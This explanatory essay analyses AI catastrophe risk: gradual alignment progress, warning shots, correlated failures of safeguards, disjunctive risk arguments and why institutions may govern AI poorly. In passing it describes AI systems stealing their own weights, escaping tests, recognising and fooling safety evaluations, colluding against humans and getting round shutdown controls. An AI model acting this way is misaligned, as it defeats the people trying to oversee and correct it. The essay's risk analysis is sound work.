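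The book compares relying on earlier alignment techniques to expecting a spacecraft tested only on Earth to survive near Mars. Kraus's main objection to this treatment of step-by-step progress is that the book never makes clear why there should be a clean break between models weak enough to study and the first models strong enough to be a point of no return. He suspects that it assumes a jump like the one from chimpanzee to human intelligence. Without such a jump, developers could use each generation of models to make the next one safer.

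A rough calculation shows how much the size of the jump between model generations could matter. Suppose alignment involves twenty serious problems, each equally likely to appear first in any of ten generations. Developers notice and fix every problem that appears in the first nine, and the tenth is the first that could kill everyone. The chance that the tenth brings no new problem is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If a hundred smaller generations covered the same range of ability, the chance that the last brings no new problem would be 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

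So small steps could help enormously, although 82% is still far below what anyone accepts for an airliner. The calculation optimistically assumes that developers find and properly fix every earlier problem. It also assumes that problems appear evenly, whereas Yudkowsky expects some to appear only once AI reaches a dangerous level of ability. Gradual progress would also continue past the tenth generation, and every later generation could kill everyone too. Developers would therefore face many critical tries instead of one, although they would have more experience each time.

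Kraus thinks help from AI systems may be the most important reason for optimism. The book answers that seeing a problem is different from being able to fix it, and that an AI able to solve alignment on its own would already be too intelligent to trust. Its supplement adds that people cannot tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus calls this last claim rather bold. He finds it hard to rule out systems capable enough to have useful ideas and aligned enough not to kill anyone.

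People can often check a proof or a short program from an AI even if they could never have written it. But if the AI's answer is that a training method will keep working on a far more intelligent system, they would have to test the method on that system to be sure, which they cannot safely do. AI could therefore speed up a great deal of alignment research, but people would still have to extrapolate from weaker systems to the far more intelligent one.

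Kraus also questions whether a misaligned superhuman system would necessarily win. Developers could make a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) harder to steal, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap models could monitor more capable ones for signs of malice. Billions of other AI agents might also oppose a takeover, though Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to collude with one another and exclude humans. If Kraus is right, better defences would raise the level of ability at which a failure becomes final, leaving more room to learn from systems below that level.

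### A few decades or an endless series

The computer scientist Stephen Casper doubts that there will be any decisive moment. In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025), he argues that history's great changes have tended to come as a series of developments that tested people's ability to adapt. He compares worries about a single critical point in AI to the beliefs of a hypothetical 1930s movement expecting nuclear utopia or doom. Nuclear weapons could have given one country control of the world in the 1940s, but no country took it. Casper expects AI to spread, as earlier transformative technologies did, and he expects some of the people who then develop it to be malicious or reckless.

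He thinks people following the best safety practices of the day are very unlikely to cause an AI catastrophe. His main example is nuclear technology. Engineers have largely solved the technical problem, since reactors produce power and bombs destroy cities when their users want them to. The danger of nuclear war remains, and its causes are institutional. He would therefore prioritize government capacity, transparency and preparation for disasters.

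One commenter on the essay replied that this "doesn't really make any sense". The commenter argued that if people manage to control or align powerful AI, it will transform their ability to coordinate and build institutions, and if they fail, they will lose all say in what happens. Either way, in the commenter's view, a pivotal period of at most a few decades will settle the outcome, and today's institutional problems will not outlast it.

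A defender of the essay replied that one crux was whether AI will become so powerful and so deeply embedded in the world that ordinary human institutions lose control to some small regime. The defender thought this unlikely and warned that people could use the idea to justify harmful actions. The commenter denied having such a regime in mind. The commenter thought that people can solve most coordination problems by being smarter, and that governments will change as much as they did after the internet and mass democracy arrived.

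That is probably too hopeful about intelligence. Two countries with a border dispute may understand each other perfectly and still want the same valley. Better advice could help them find or verify a compromise, but it could also help either side win. The commenter is more convincing in saying that a technology which may replace human decision-makers differs from one that only gives them more powerful weapons. After each nuclear crisis, humans were still in charge and could try to do better next time.

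Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, objected that lasting safety is impossible unless somebody solves alignment. Casper replied that people are more likely than not already good enough at it. Byrnes disagreed. He argued that to avoid extinction, people must either never build superintelligence or both invent adequate safety practices and make sure everyone follows them, and he considers all of these very hard. Much of their disagreement comes from their different views of alignment. Someone who thinks developers can already align their systems will expect failures to come from careless or malicious people, whom institutions have long experience in dealing with. That experience is much less reassuring to someone who expects alignment techniques to stop working on more capable systems.

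The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives some support to the idea of a long series, since it finds that AI spreads slowly where safety is critical. It draws on a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. Slow adoption gives hospitals, courts and their regulators time to discover small errors before large ones. It protects less against the accident that worries Yudkowsky, which could begin on a developer's own computers before any hospital or court had adopted the system.

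An endless series is not obviously safer either. Because yearly risks add up, Casper's institutions would have to keep reducing the risk or make sure they can survive each failure. The commenter's institutions would have to last only a few decades but perform very well almost from the start.

### Whether trial and error still works

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the classic defence of trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that a rule forbidding any trial until somebody has proved it safe also prevents people from gaining the knowledge that makes things safe. People learn which parts of a machine wear out by running it, and they learn a drug's rarer side effects by giving it to patients. Wildavsky therefore generally preferred resilience to attempts to foresee every danger.

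His argument assumes that somebody survives the error and can learn from it. A forager can learn about many mushroom species by nibbling a small piece and waiting, because the worst result is a bad stomach. But death cap symptoms may take half a day to appear, and by then the poison may already be destroying the liver. People know this because others ate death caps and their neighbours drew the right conclusion. If an error killed all of humanity, nobody would be left to learn from it.

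So the defence fails for a trial that could kill everyone. But this does not justify forbidding all trials, because most experiments on AI carry no serious risk of extinction. Wildavsky's point applies fully to those experiments, since researchers who had to prove a model safe before running it would never learn how models go wrong. Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky depends on researchers being able to run such experiments.

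Even a ban on superintelligence like the one Yudkowsky and Soares propose would face this problem. Yudkowsky's hopeful case assumed both a century and unlimited retries, and a ban would provide only the time. Unless the ban allowed research on weaker systems, people might know little more about alignment when it ended than when it began.

It is hard to decide where the safe trials end. A mushroom guide marks the deadly species because people have already identified them, but nobody knows at what level of ability an AI failure would become unrecoverable. A regulator that sets the limit too low gives up knowledge it could have gained safely, but setting it too high is much worse because the regulator may not be able to correct the mistake, so it makes sense to leave a wide margin. How wide depends on whether dangerous abilities arrive gradually, and Kraus and the book disagree about that.

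### When a warning shot teaches something

Many people hope that a limited AI failure will alert everyone to the danger of a larger one. Kraus thinks the years before superintelligence could easily bring visible disruptions, including job losses, deepfake scams and bioterrorism, and that public alarm could lead governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares play down this possibility in their supplement, arguing that "[h]umanity isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus replies that such a sweeping claim would need a book of its own. Responding well to a shock also requires learning the right lesson from it.

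Governments and developers can learn from a failure only if someone notices it. With most technologies, detection is mainly a matter of having enough sensors and inspectors, because a machine such as a boiler does not conceal its defects. A misaligned AI may have a reason to hide its failures, and it becomes better at hiding them as its abilities grow. The book illustrates this with Sable, a fictional AI that secretly steals its own weights and runs a copy of itself that nobody is monitoring.

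People also have to explain the failure correctly. Intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's cyberattacks, and nobody suspects an AI when Sable starts a plague that lasts for years. Kraus considers this implausible in a world with AI that advanced, and he is probably right that somebody would at least ask whether an AI was responsible. Subtler mistakes seem more likely. A developer might correctly determine that a model escaped from a test because of a misconfigured network, then fix the settings and close the case without finding out why the model had tried to escape.

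A warning shot also has to be small enough to survive, as the incidents of 2026 were, and it has to leave the institutions that need to learn from it in working order. A government dealing with a collapsed power grid may have nobody to spare to investigate the model that caused it.

Finally, the failure has to resemble the larger danger. People would learn about something else from most of the disruptions on Kraus's list. A wave of deepfake scams might lead to a good law against fraud without anyone learning about losing control of an AI. People can even learn the wrong lesson from a failure. If developers patch a weak model and it then behaves well, they may gain confidence in a method that will not work on a stronger one.

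A small AI failure is unlikely to be similar to a catastrophe. People usually survive an AI failure because the system was weak, had few permissions or attempted something minor. Each of those reasons also makes the failure a poorer guide to what a powerful system would do with more freedom. The most useful warning would probably come from a highly capable system that attempted something catastrophic and was stopped by a safeguard. Its developers would learn what the system would attempt and that the safeguard had held once, but not whether it would hold against a system that had studied the first attempt.

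## Whether safeguards fail separately or together

A safeguard that worked once may fail the next time, so few people would want to depend on just one. Testers can look for dangerous abilities before a model's release, outside auditors can check the testers' work, and a regulator can block the release. If they all miss something, a response team can try to shut the model down. How much these safeguards protect people depends on how good each one is, but it can depend even more on whether they all fail for the same reason.

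### Multiplying successes and multiplying failures

Some plans succeed only if every part of them succeeds. A traveller who has to catch seven trains in a row, with an 80% chance of catching each one, multiplies the chances of success:

0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21

The journey will go as planned only about 21% of the time. To have a 90% chance of completing it, the traveller would need about a 98.5% chance of catching each train.

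Backups work the other way round, because one is enough. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and harm occurs only when all three fail, the chances of failure multiply:

0.1³ = 0.001

Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Its attraction is that three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together only 0.1% of the time, provided their failures are independent.

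Both results assume that the parts succeed or fail independently. In general, the chance that three things all happen is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B),

where each later figure has to take account of what has already happened. If the only threat to the traveller's journey is a strike that would stop all seven trains, the chance of completing it is 80% instead of 21%. If the three safeguards always fail together, they fail 10% of the time instead of 0.1%. Dependence of this kind therefore helps a plan that needs every part to work, and weakens one that relies on backups.

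A hospital may have three backup generators, but if they all stand in the same basement, one flood can disable them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and even an uncommon one matters a great deal. Suppose each safeguard still fails 10% of the time, but a tenth of those failures come from a single cause that disables all three. That cause strikes 1% of the time. Each safeguard also fails separately about 9% of the time, so the chance that all three fail is

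0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.011

or about 1.1%, roughly ten times the figure for independent safeguards. Nearly all of that comes from the shared cause. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would lower the total only to about 1.0%. Halving the shared cause would lower it to about 0.6%, even if each safeguard still failed 10% of the time.

### Everything that has to go right

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares puts humanity in the traveller's position. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Soares thinks it is more than 90% likely to bring ruin within our lifetimes. By "disjunctive" he means that any one of many failures would be enough to cause ruin, so survival requires a lot of things to go right at once. He sorts them into three groups:

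- The world has to be in a state where somebody can use AGI to make things good. Some way of using an early AGI to prevent the world's destruction has to exist, and a leading organisation has to know of it and accept it. That organisation also needs time to build and align its system, which probably means either a lead of several years or rivals who are all cautious and friendly. No government can blunder in a way that stops it.
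- Researchers have to solve alignment well enough for good people to use AGI safely. Their work has to be central to how developers build AGI, and they have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. They also need problems that many people can work on at once, or else a great deal of time. They have to do much of this before there is an AGI to study, unless the world can hold off from deploying a misaligned one.
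- The organisation that gets there first has to behave well. Its teams have to care about alignment in the right way, and its managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under immense pressure. Staff have to spot warning signs and may need a lot of influence to make anyone listen. The organisation also has to avoid splitting up or leaking its technology and insights, since a leak could cut the time it has for alignment from three years to six months.

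That makes about sixteen conditions, and Soares says the list is incomplete. If sixteen independent conditions each had an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all of them held would be less than 3%, and at 90% each it would be about 19%. But Soares gives no figures for the individual conditions and calls the list a toy model. His estimate also leaves out deliberate misuse, because he is fairly optimistic about how an organisation that had met all these conditions would behave.

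He concedes that some conditions can substitute for others, since a good enough technical solution might make good management or worldwide coordination unnecessary. This could change the answer a great deal. If the full list gave a 5% chance of survival, and there were a separate 20% chance that alignment is easy enough for even a careless company to get right, the total chance of survival would be 24% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05). Most of that would come from the chance that alignment is easy, so adding more conditions to the list would barely lower the total.

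Commenters on Soares's post pointed out other omissions. One objected that Soares assumes, without saying so, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Another defended the assumption by citing AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed 2,500 years of human thought about Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself, but admitted that this proves nothing about science in the physical world, where a system may have to wait weeks for an experiment to finish. A third mentioned the possibility of a warning shot followed by a huge effort to avert disaster, and the possibility that AGI is further away than Soares thinks.

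### The multiple-stage fallacy

A long list of conditions can make almost anything look unlikely. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates this with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. By late March Trump had passed four of them, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination, while Silver's figures for the two remaining stages implied 25%.

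The fallacy combines several mistakes, and Yudkowsky calls the whole method "doomed". People multiply the chances of the stages without asking how likely each would be if the earlier ones had happened. Even those who do ask usually adjust too little, because imagining that Trump has won four stages is less persuasive than watching him do it. People also overlook other routes to the same result. Trump, for example, won enough delegates to avoid the sixth stage, a fight at the convention. Finally, people tend to choose moderate probabilities, so adding stages lowers the answer, and a sceptic has a reason to keep adding them.

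Writers at MIRI have mostly used this objection against people who are less worried than they are. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated at least a 5% risk of catastrophe from AI by 2070. Soares replied, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, that the figure was much too low. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, made the charge against the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, who had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The blogger thought that people had a 90% chance of building AI able to seize power. He then gave a 30% chance that ordinary training would leave it misaligned, 30% that better methods would fail too, 40% that nobody would catch it and shut it down in time, and 80% that it could then win:

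0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

The result is a 2.6% chance of catastrophe from misalignment, which the blogger himself considers insanely high.

As in the hospital, there are four obstacles between a powerful AI and disaster. The blogger anticipated the objection, saying he had estimated each stage on the assumption that the earlier ones had gone wrong. Harms answers that saying this does not make the figures right. If ordinary training fails because alignment is much harder than people thought, better methods are more likely to fail too. Raising the chance that those methods fail from 30% to 60%, and the chance that the AI is not shut down in time from 40% to 60%, would triple the blogger's result to about 7.8%. Harms also points to routes outside the five stages, including a gradual loss of human power and the deliberate misuse of an aligned system. The blogger had estimated misuse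 separately, at 8%.

Listing many dangers can make disaster look too likely, just as listing many obstacles can make it look too unlikely. In *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a forum user called TFD points out that slightly overestimating the probability of each danger will greatly overestimate the total. Twenty independent dangers of 1% each add up to about 18%, but someone who puts each at 5% will get about 64%. TFD says people rarely do this calculation and simply call the case "disjunctive", which hides the overestimate.

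The forecaster Nuño Sempere, who puts the chance of doom at about 10%, thinks AI risk is more like a chain of steps than a set of separate dangers. For instance, an AI would first have to cause a great catastrophe, which would then have to lead to extinction. He thinks a low estimate from a method like Carlsmith's could mean either that the method is biased or that the disaster really does need many steps, and he would give both explanations some weight.

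Sempere also complained that Soares states many beliefs in his post but gives few mechanisms, pathways or opposing considerations. Readers have to judge each condition by how plausible it sounds. The complaint is fair for most of the list. For example, Soares does not explain why an organisation would need to avoid every leak, or how much a small leak would shorten its lead. He refers readers to Yudkowsky's longer arguments, but those are mainly about alignment, with much less on how companies and governments would behave.

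### Competence as a shared cause

Soares anticipates the charge that he has committed the fallacy in reverse, by multiplying low chances of success for things that tend to succeed or fail together. He agrees that they do, because all his conditions depend on a society's general competence, and a society able to meet one could probably meet the others too. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the separate chances. He says his estimate of the chance of survival cannot fall below the chance that he is wrong about how competent humanity will be, however many problems he lists.

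He doesn't find this reassuring, because he thinks such competence is low. His main evidence is the US government's response to Covid, in which it banned private tests, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought, and warned citizens not to use such equipment. He says his whole argument could fail if humanity quickly became much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else.

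His answer handles the arithmetic well. Suppose each of the sixteen conditions would hold 97% of the time in a competent world and half the time in an incompetent one. All sixteen would then hold about 61% of the time in the competent world and almost never in the incompetent one. If the chance that the world is competent is 10%, the chance of survival is about 6%; if it is 40%, the chance of survival is about 25%. In the second case, someone who averaged each condition's probability across the two worlds and treated the conditions as independent would get about 0.25% instead of 25%, which is about a hundred times too low.

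But by the same arithmetic, the long list barely affects the estimate, which now depends almost entirely on one judgement about competence. Soares supports that judgement with a few examples from one emergency, but the same government also helped bring vaccines into use within a year of the publication of the virus's genome. Sempere thinks the Department of Defense, which he considers much more competent, would probably handle a threat from AGI, and he cites US efforts to keep chipmaking equipment from China. Competence clearly varies with the institution and the task, so a single figure for all of humanity is a very rough guide.

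Some of the conditions also have little to do with competence. For example, the nature of the alignment problem determines whether many researchers can work on it at once or have to wait for one another's results. An excellent government could not change that, although it could give them more time.

Soares says less about alternative routes to safety, and overlooking these is another part of the fallacy. His list mostly assumes that safety comes from somebody using an AGI to protect the world. By 2025 he and Yudkowsky were proposing a ban on superintelligence, which would make several of the conditions inside the first organisation unnecessary, at least while it lasted. A ban would also have to meet demanding conditions, but the total probability of safety should include its chance of success.

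### When overseers cannot understand the system

Checks on power may also fail from a common cause. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and the people they govern can roughly understand one another. He tests this assumption on an extreme case, a superintelligence that does one limited public job, such as checking whether countries obey a treaty. Humans can override it, must regularly renew its mandate, and have aligned it at least well enough that it tries to do the job. Rost applies six checks to this arrangement.

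| Check | What it requires | How a superintelligence strains it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can follow the reasons for decisions | Its reasoning may be beyond human understanding |
| Accountability | Overseers can see what it does, question it and penalise it | Overseers cannot judge its explanations |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its decisions | They lack the practical ability to do so |
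| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | It may be able to get round the controls |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government cannot | It outperforms them so often that they keep handing it more work |
| Institutional resilience | Government keeps working if one part fails | Too much depends on a single system |

The checks on a central bank can fail separately because the gap in ability between the bank and its overseers is smaller than with advanced AI. If the bank explains its reasoning badly, legislators can still question its governor, and politicians can still appoint someone else, because legislators have their own economists and can see whether prices are rising too fast. If nobody could tell whether the bank was doing well, these checks would fail together, since legislators would not know what to ask and politicians would not know whether to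 replace the governor.

Rost finds that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all need this independent ability to evaluate, so all three weaken together if it disappears. He does not extend this claim to the other three checks, corrigibility, subsidiarity and resilience, which fail through different mechanisms. For example, a system can be hard to switch off even when people fully understand it.

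He considers the objection that his result was inevitable because he took his checks from democratic theory, in which people are expected to understand their rulers, and applied them to something that people by definition cannot understand. He replies that existing institutions get varied results on the same checks, so not everything fails them. That is true, but he also defines a gap in ability as "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate a system well enough to keep these checks working. It follows almost from the definition that the checks fail beyond that point. It would be more useful to ask how soon real systems could reach it.

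Rost thinks that the pattern can appear well before superintelligence, wherever AI becomes more capable faster than people develop tools for interpreting it. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* he looks for it in six existing arrangements. He counts how many of the six checks are strained or failing in each of the five that actually govern AI:

| Arrangement | Checks strained or failing |
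|---|---|
| Software that predicts reoffending, used in US sentencing | 3 |
| US regulation of medical devices that use AI | 1 |
| The EU's AI Act | 3 |
| The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models | 4 |
| AI developers' voluntary commitments | 6 |

The sixth arrangement, international nuclear inspection, serves only as a comparison.

The count does not rise steadily with the AI's capability. Medical devices are more sophisticated than sentencing software, yet their regulator does best, probably because it has legal powers and long experience. The developers' commitments cover the most capable systems but are also the weakest institutions in the group, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the AI's capability from that of the institution's weakness. Rost acknowledges this, and he gave all the ratings himself.

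The sentencing software gives the best reason to think that safeguards can fail together without superintelligence. It strains legitimacy, accountability and non-domination, although the best-known program is a simple statistical model that predicts reoffending only slightly better than untrained volunteers. Anyone with statistical training could assess the model if its developer didn't treat the details as a trade secret. Withholding one source of information can therefore weaken several checks at once, even when the system is simple. A court or legislature could solve much of this problem by ordering disclosure, but disclosure would help less with a system whose reasoning nobody could follow.

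Today's most capable models fall between those extremes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* cites research in which these models recognised safety tests with nearly 80% accuracy. An evaluator with access to a model's weights and training records may therefore still not know how it will behave in use. However, Rost finds that regulators need less understanding to use shutdown powers, since they can order a company to turn off a system without knowing how it works. They still need some reason to give the order.

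### Four safeguards for one model

Suppose a developer has built a dangerous model, and four safeguards could catch the danger: the developer's own tests, an outside audit, a regulator and an incident response team. If each had a 10% chance of missing it, and their failures were independent, the chance that all four would miss it would be 1 in 10,000.

A single safeguard can also be a chain in which every step has to work. For the audit to stop the model, auditors have to get access to it, bring out the dangerous behaviour in their tests and report it clearly, and somebody with authority has to act on the report. If each step works 90% of the time, the audit works only about 66% of the time. If all four safeguards were chains like this, all four would fail together about 1.4% of the time, even with no shared cause.

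Safeguards would probably share several weaknesses. Auditors may run the same tests as the developer, and a regulator without its own laboratory may only read both sets of results. Those three safeguards then amount to little more than one test, which a model could pass by recognising it. Shared software has the same drawback. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes its testing platform, Inspect, so that others can check models without building everything themselves, but a model that learned to recognise Inspect's tests could mislead everyone who relied on them.

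Everyone may also depend on the developer for information. The developer decides which version of the model auditors see and which records they can read. As Rost notes, UK developers can refuse the institute access to a model before release, and nobody has to tell Parliament when they do. Even the US regulator of medical devices relies heavily on manufacturers' own reports once a device is on sale. The response team may depend on the developer too, if the company's monitoring is the only way to learn that something has gone wrong.

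Suppose half the failures of the first three safeguards come from models that recognise the shared tests. Each safeguard still misses 10% of dangerous models, but 5% now get past all three. If the response team fails independently 10% of the time, the chance that nobody stops a dangerous model is about 0.5%, or fifty times the original estimate. If a model that fools the tests also has a 50% chance of hiding from the developer's monitoring, the figure rises to about 2.5%.

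Adding another auditor who used the same tests would barely change these numbers. An auditor who wrote new tests and kept them secret would help more, although a capable model might still detect that it was being tested. Laws that guarantee auditors access would stop developers from choosing what auditors see. Meters on a data centre's electricity supply could reveal an undeclared training run without relying on the developer's reports or the model's behaviour, but they could not show what the model would do.

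The response team could have a switch that works even if nobody understands the model. Someone would still have to decide to use it, perhaps on weak evidence and against the wishes of a company that would lose millions of dollars an hour. Engineers could make the switch automatic, so that the model stops whenever its monitoring fails. That would remove the delay of a human decision, but a broken monitor could then shut down a hospital's software.

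## Why human institutions are said to fall short

Soares's low estimate of humanity's chances depends mostly on his low opinion of its institutions, which he supports with a few examples from Covid. Nine years earlier, in 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, asked whether the world's elites would navigate the creation of AI "just fine". By elites he meant the people with the most power to decide, such as government and company leaders.

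He gave four reasons for concern. Otherwise smart people said unreasonable things about AI safety. Many of those who had thought AI was close had not taken safety very seriously. Elites had handled other important matters badly, including climate change, the Iraq War and the 2008 financial crisis. And AI might arrive suddenly, leaving little time to prepare.

Muehlhauser then built a case for hope from an outline by the researcher Carl Shulman, though he did not endorse it. The argument is that visible signs will probably precede powerful AI, and that elites who see them will probably take safety measures, as they did against asteroids. These measures will probably work, partly because leaders can identify good experts with simple rules, such as looking for Nobel prizes, and partly because early AI systems can help with safety research.

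He doubted all three steps. He thought there was a more than 10% chance of no visible signs, that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and that their measures would be insufficient. Since the case needs all three steps, even moderate doubts about each weaken it considerably. The incidents of 2026 make the first step look much more likely to hold than it did in 2013, so the disagreement is now mainly about what elites do after a warning.

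In *Elites and AI*, Muehlhauser answered his own question with "probably not" and collected other people's opinions. The cryptographer Wei Dai expected a last-minute scramble to slow AI down that would probably come too late to matter. Anna Salamon, a MIRI researcher, was more hopeful, pointing out that Germany would have benefited from getting the atomic bomb first, but nobody benefits if AI kills everyone. Christiano expected developers to face slightly easier control problems before each hard one, and to have strong commercial reasons for solving them.

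Muehlhauser warned that his collection was not representative and proved little. It is more useful for the causes of failure that people proposed, many of which also appear in later writing. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of research problems, lists poor scientific understanding, slow bureaucracies, competition between companies, capture of regulators and weak international cooperation. These writers read one another, so their agreement is not strong evidence, and some of the causes are better supported than others.

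### Too little expertise

Most people who understand advanced AI work for the companies that build it. According to an article on the website Just Security, about 20% of new AI PhDs went into industry two decades ago, and about 70% do now. Industry also released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2022.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes part of governments' difficulty to fixed pay scales and slow hiring. If an engineer has two weeks to answer a company's offer, and an agency needs six months to make one at a third of the salary, the agency could lose her even if she would rather work for the public. But any body that oversees AI would have to compete for the same few people, so the paper does not treat the problem as unique to governments.

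Even good staff would depend on what developers chose to show them. Bengio and colleagues note that companies usually disclose little about their training data, and that the leading ones have internal systems more capable than any the public can use. Outsiders cannot check a developer's claims by building their own version, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. Several jurisdictions have recently begun to require disclosures and incident reports, but it is too early to know how useful these will be.

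Regulators don't have to know as much as developers. A food inspector can close a filthy kitchen without being able to cook. But food inspectors have reliable thermometers, while tests for dangerous AI abilities are still unreliable, so AI regulators need more judgement of their own.

### Laws that take years

Legal scholars call the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technology the "pacing problem" (*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, 2026). Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and implement. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), 81% of a panel of experts on European AI policy thought it likely or very likely that AI would outpace regulators over the next ten years.

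Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months. A two-year legislative process contains six such periods, so the length grows by a factor of

2⁶ = 64.

A system that could do a one-hour task when legislators introduced a bill could do a task of 64 hours, or eight working days, by the time they passed it.

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task it can complete with 50% success, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic (June 2026), in *When AI builds itself*, says the horizon doubles roughly every four months. The UK's AI Security Institute (May 2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires 80% success.

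Other estimates give very different answers. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which would mean growth of about 300-fold in two years. Its figure for the whole period since 2019 was nearer seven months, which would mean about 11-fold. The same table includes a real case close to the example: GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, released 29 months later, had one of 214 minutes, about 61 times as long. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

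A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody could confirm the 64-hour figure. A longer horizon also does not automatically make a law obsolete. A law against fraud does not need an amendment when software can work for eight days instead of one hour, though a rule that exempts systems because they cannot work unsupervised for a whole day might need one very quickly.

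The EU's AI Act shows how long a major law can take. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the Act's postponed dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the main terms |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The first bans on certain uses apply |
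| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply |
| July 2026 | An amendment postponing the high-risk duties enters into force |
| December 2027 | The first group of high-risk duties applies, instead of August 2026 |
| August 2028 | The second group applies, instead of August 2027 |

The Act took more than three years to become law, and its last duties for high-risk systems will apply more than seven years after the proposal. The Commission's first draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, so negotiators had to add them.

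That addition is also evidence of some flexibility. About a year after ChatGPT appeared, negotiators agreed on rules for a kind of product the draft had not anticipated, and the duties took effect less than three years after ChatGPT's release. The postponed duties concern uses such as screening job applicants. The Commission proposed the delay because the technical standards were not ready. The EU was therefore slowest at working out the details companies would need to comply.

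Revising a rule can be slow too. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how US agencies face so many procedural demands that they increasingly issue informal guidance instead of formal rules. This is quicker but makes them less accountable to the public.

### Too early or too late

Starting sooner would not necessarily solve the problem. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a society can easily change a technology but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025).

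A hospital that is considering an AI system to schedule its operations could easily refuse it, but has no evidence of a fault. Five years later, it may find that the system regularly puts some patients too far down the list. By then the scheduling staff have left, the surgeons' contracts are based on the new timetable, and switching the system off would delay hundreds of operations.

Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. As Just Security explains, he saw more promise in keeping decisions flexible or reversible than in trying to predict every harm. The hospital could keep two schedulers, practise working without the system, and buy it on a contract that allows a quick exit. This is good advice for most uses of AI, but it cannot help after an unrecoverable failure. To prevent one, people would have to keep earlier decisions reversible, such as whether to give a system more computing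 power or internet access, and reverse them before seeing the harm.

### Private interests

Companies also have reasons to take more risk than the public would want. Suppose three months of extra testing would cost a developer $50 million in lost sales and prevent an expected $400 million of harm. If the developer would bear only $20 million of that harm, through lawsuits and lost reputation, testing would leave it $30 million worse off, although society would gain $350 million. A competitor that skips the tests may also take its customers.

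Courts can narrow the gap by making companies pay for the harm they cause. Bengio and colleagues are unsure how well this will work for AI, because victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and because developers, application builders and users share responsibility. Lawsuits also deter a company only up to its value, so a firm worth $10 billion has as much to lose from a $10 billion disaster as from one a hundred times larger.

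*Elites and AI* quotes the economist James Miller on a stranger incentive. He imagined a racehorse with poor odds, and fine print on the racing form stating that the world ends if she loses. Suppose she has a 20% chance of winning and pays three dollars for every dollar bet. Normally that is a bad bet, because it returns an average of 60 cents per dollar. But if she loses, the gambler won't be alive to need the money, so a gambler who cares only about money should bet everything. Miller feared that investors might treat superhuman AI the same way.

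The economist Robin Hanson replied that Miller's assumptions were extreme and unlikely, without saying why. One weakness of Miller's argument is that it assumes the gambler's bet doesn't affect the race. A small investor may believe that others will build the AI anyway, but as Salamon pointed out, a founder whose decision makes the race more likely is also gambling with his own life. Even without Miller's reasoning, though, a company can take too much risk if it is a little too optimistic about its own safety work while a competitor is catching up.

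Regulators are supposed to correct such incentives, but the industry may capture them, so that they serve the companies they oversee. If a weak rule saves one company $200 million a year and costs each of 100 million citizens $2, the company can afford a team of lobbyists, while hardly any citizen would spend an afternoon opposing the rule. For this reason, Dickinson expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them. A shortage of expertise makes capture easier, because an agency that cannot evaluate a model has to ask people in the industry.

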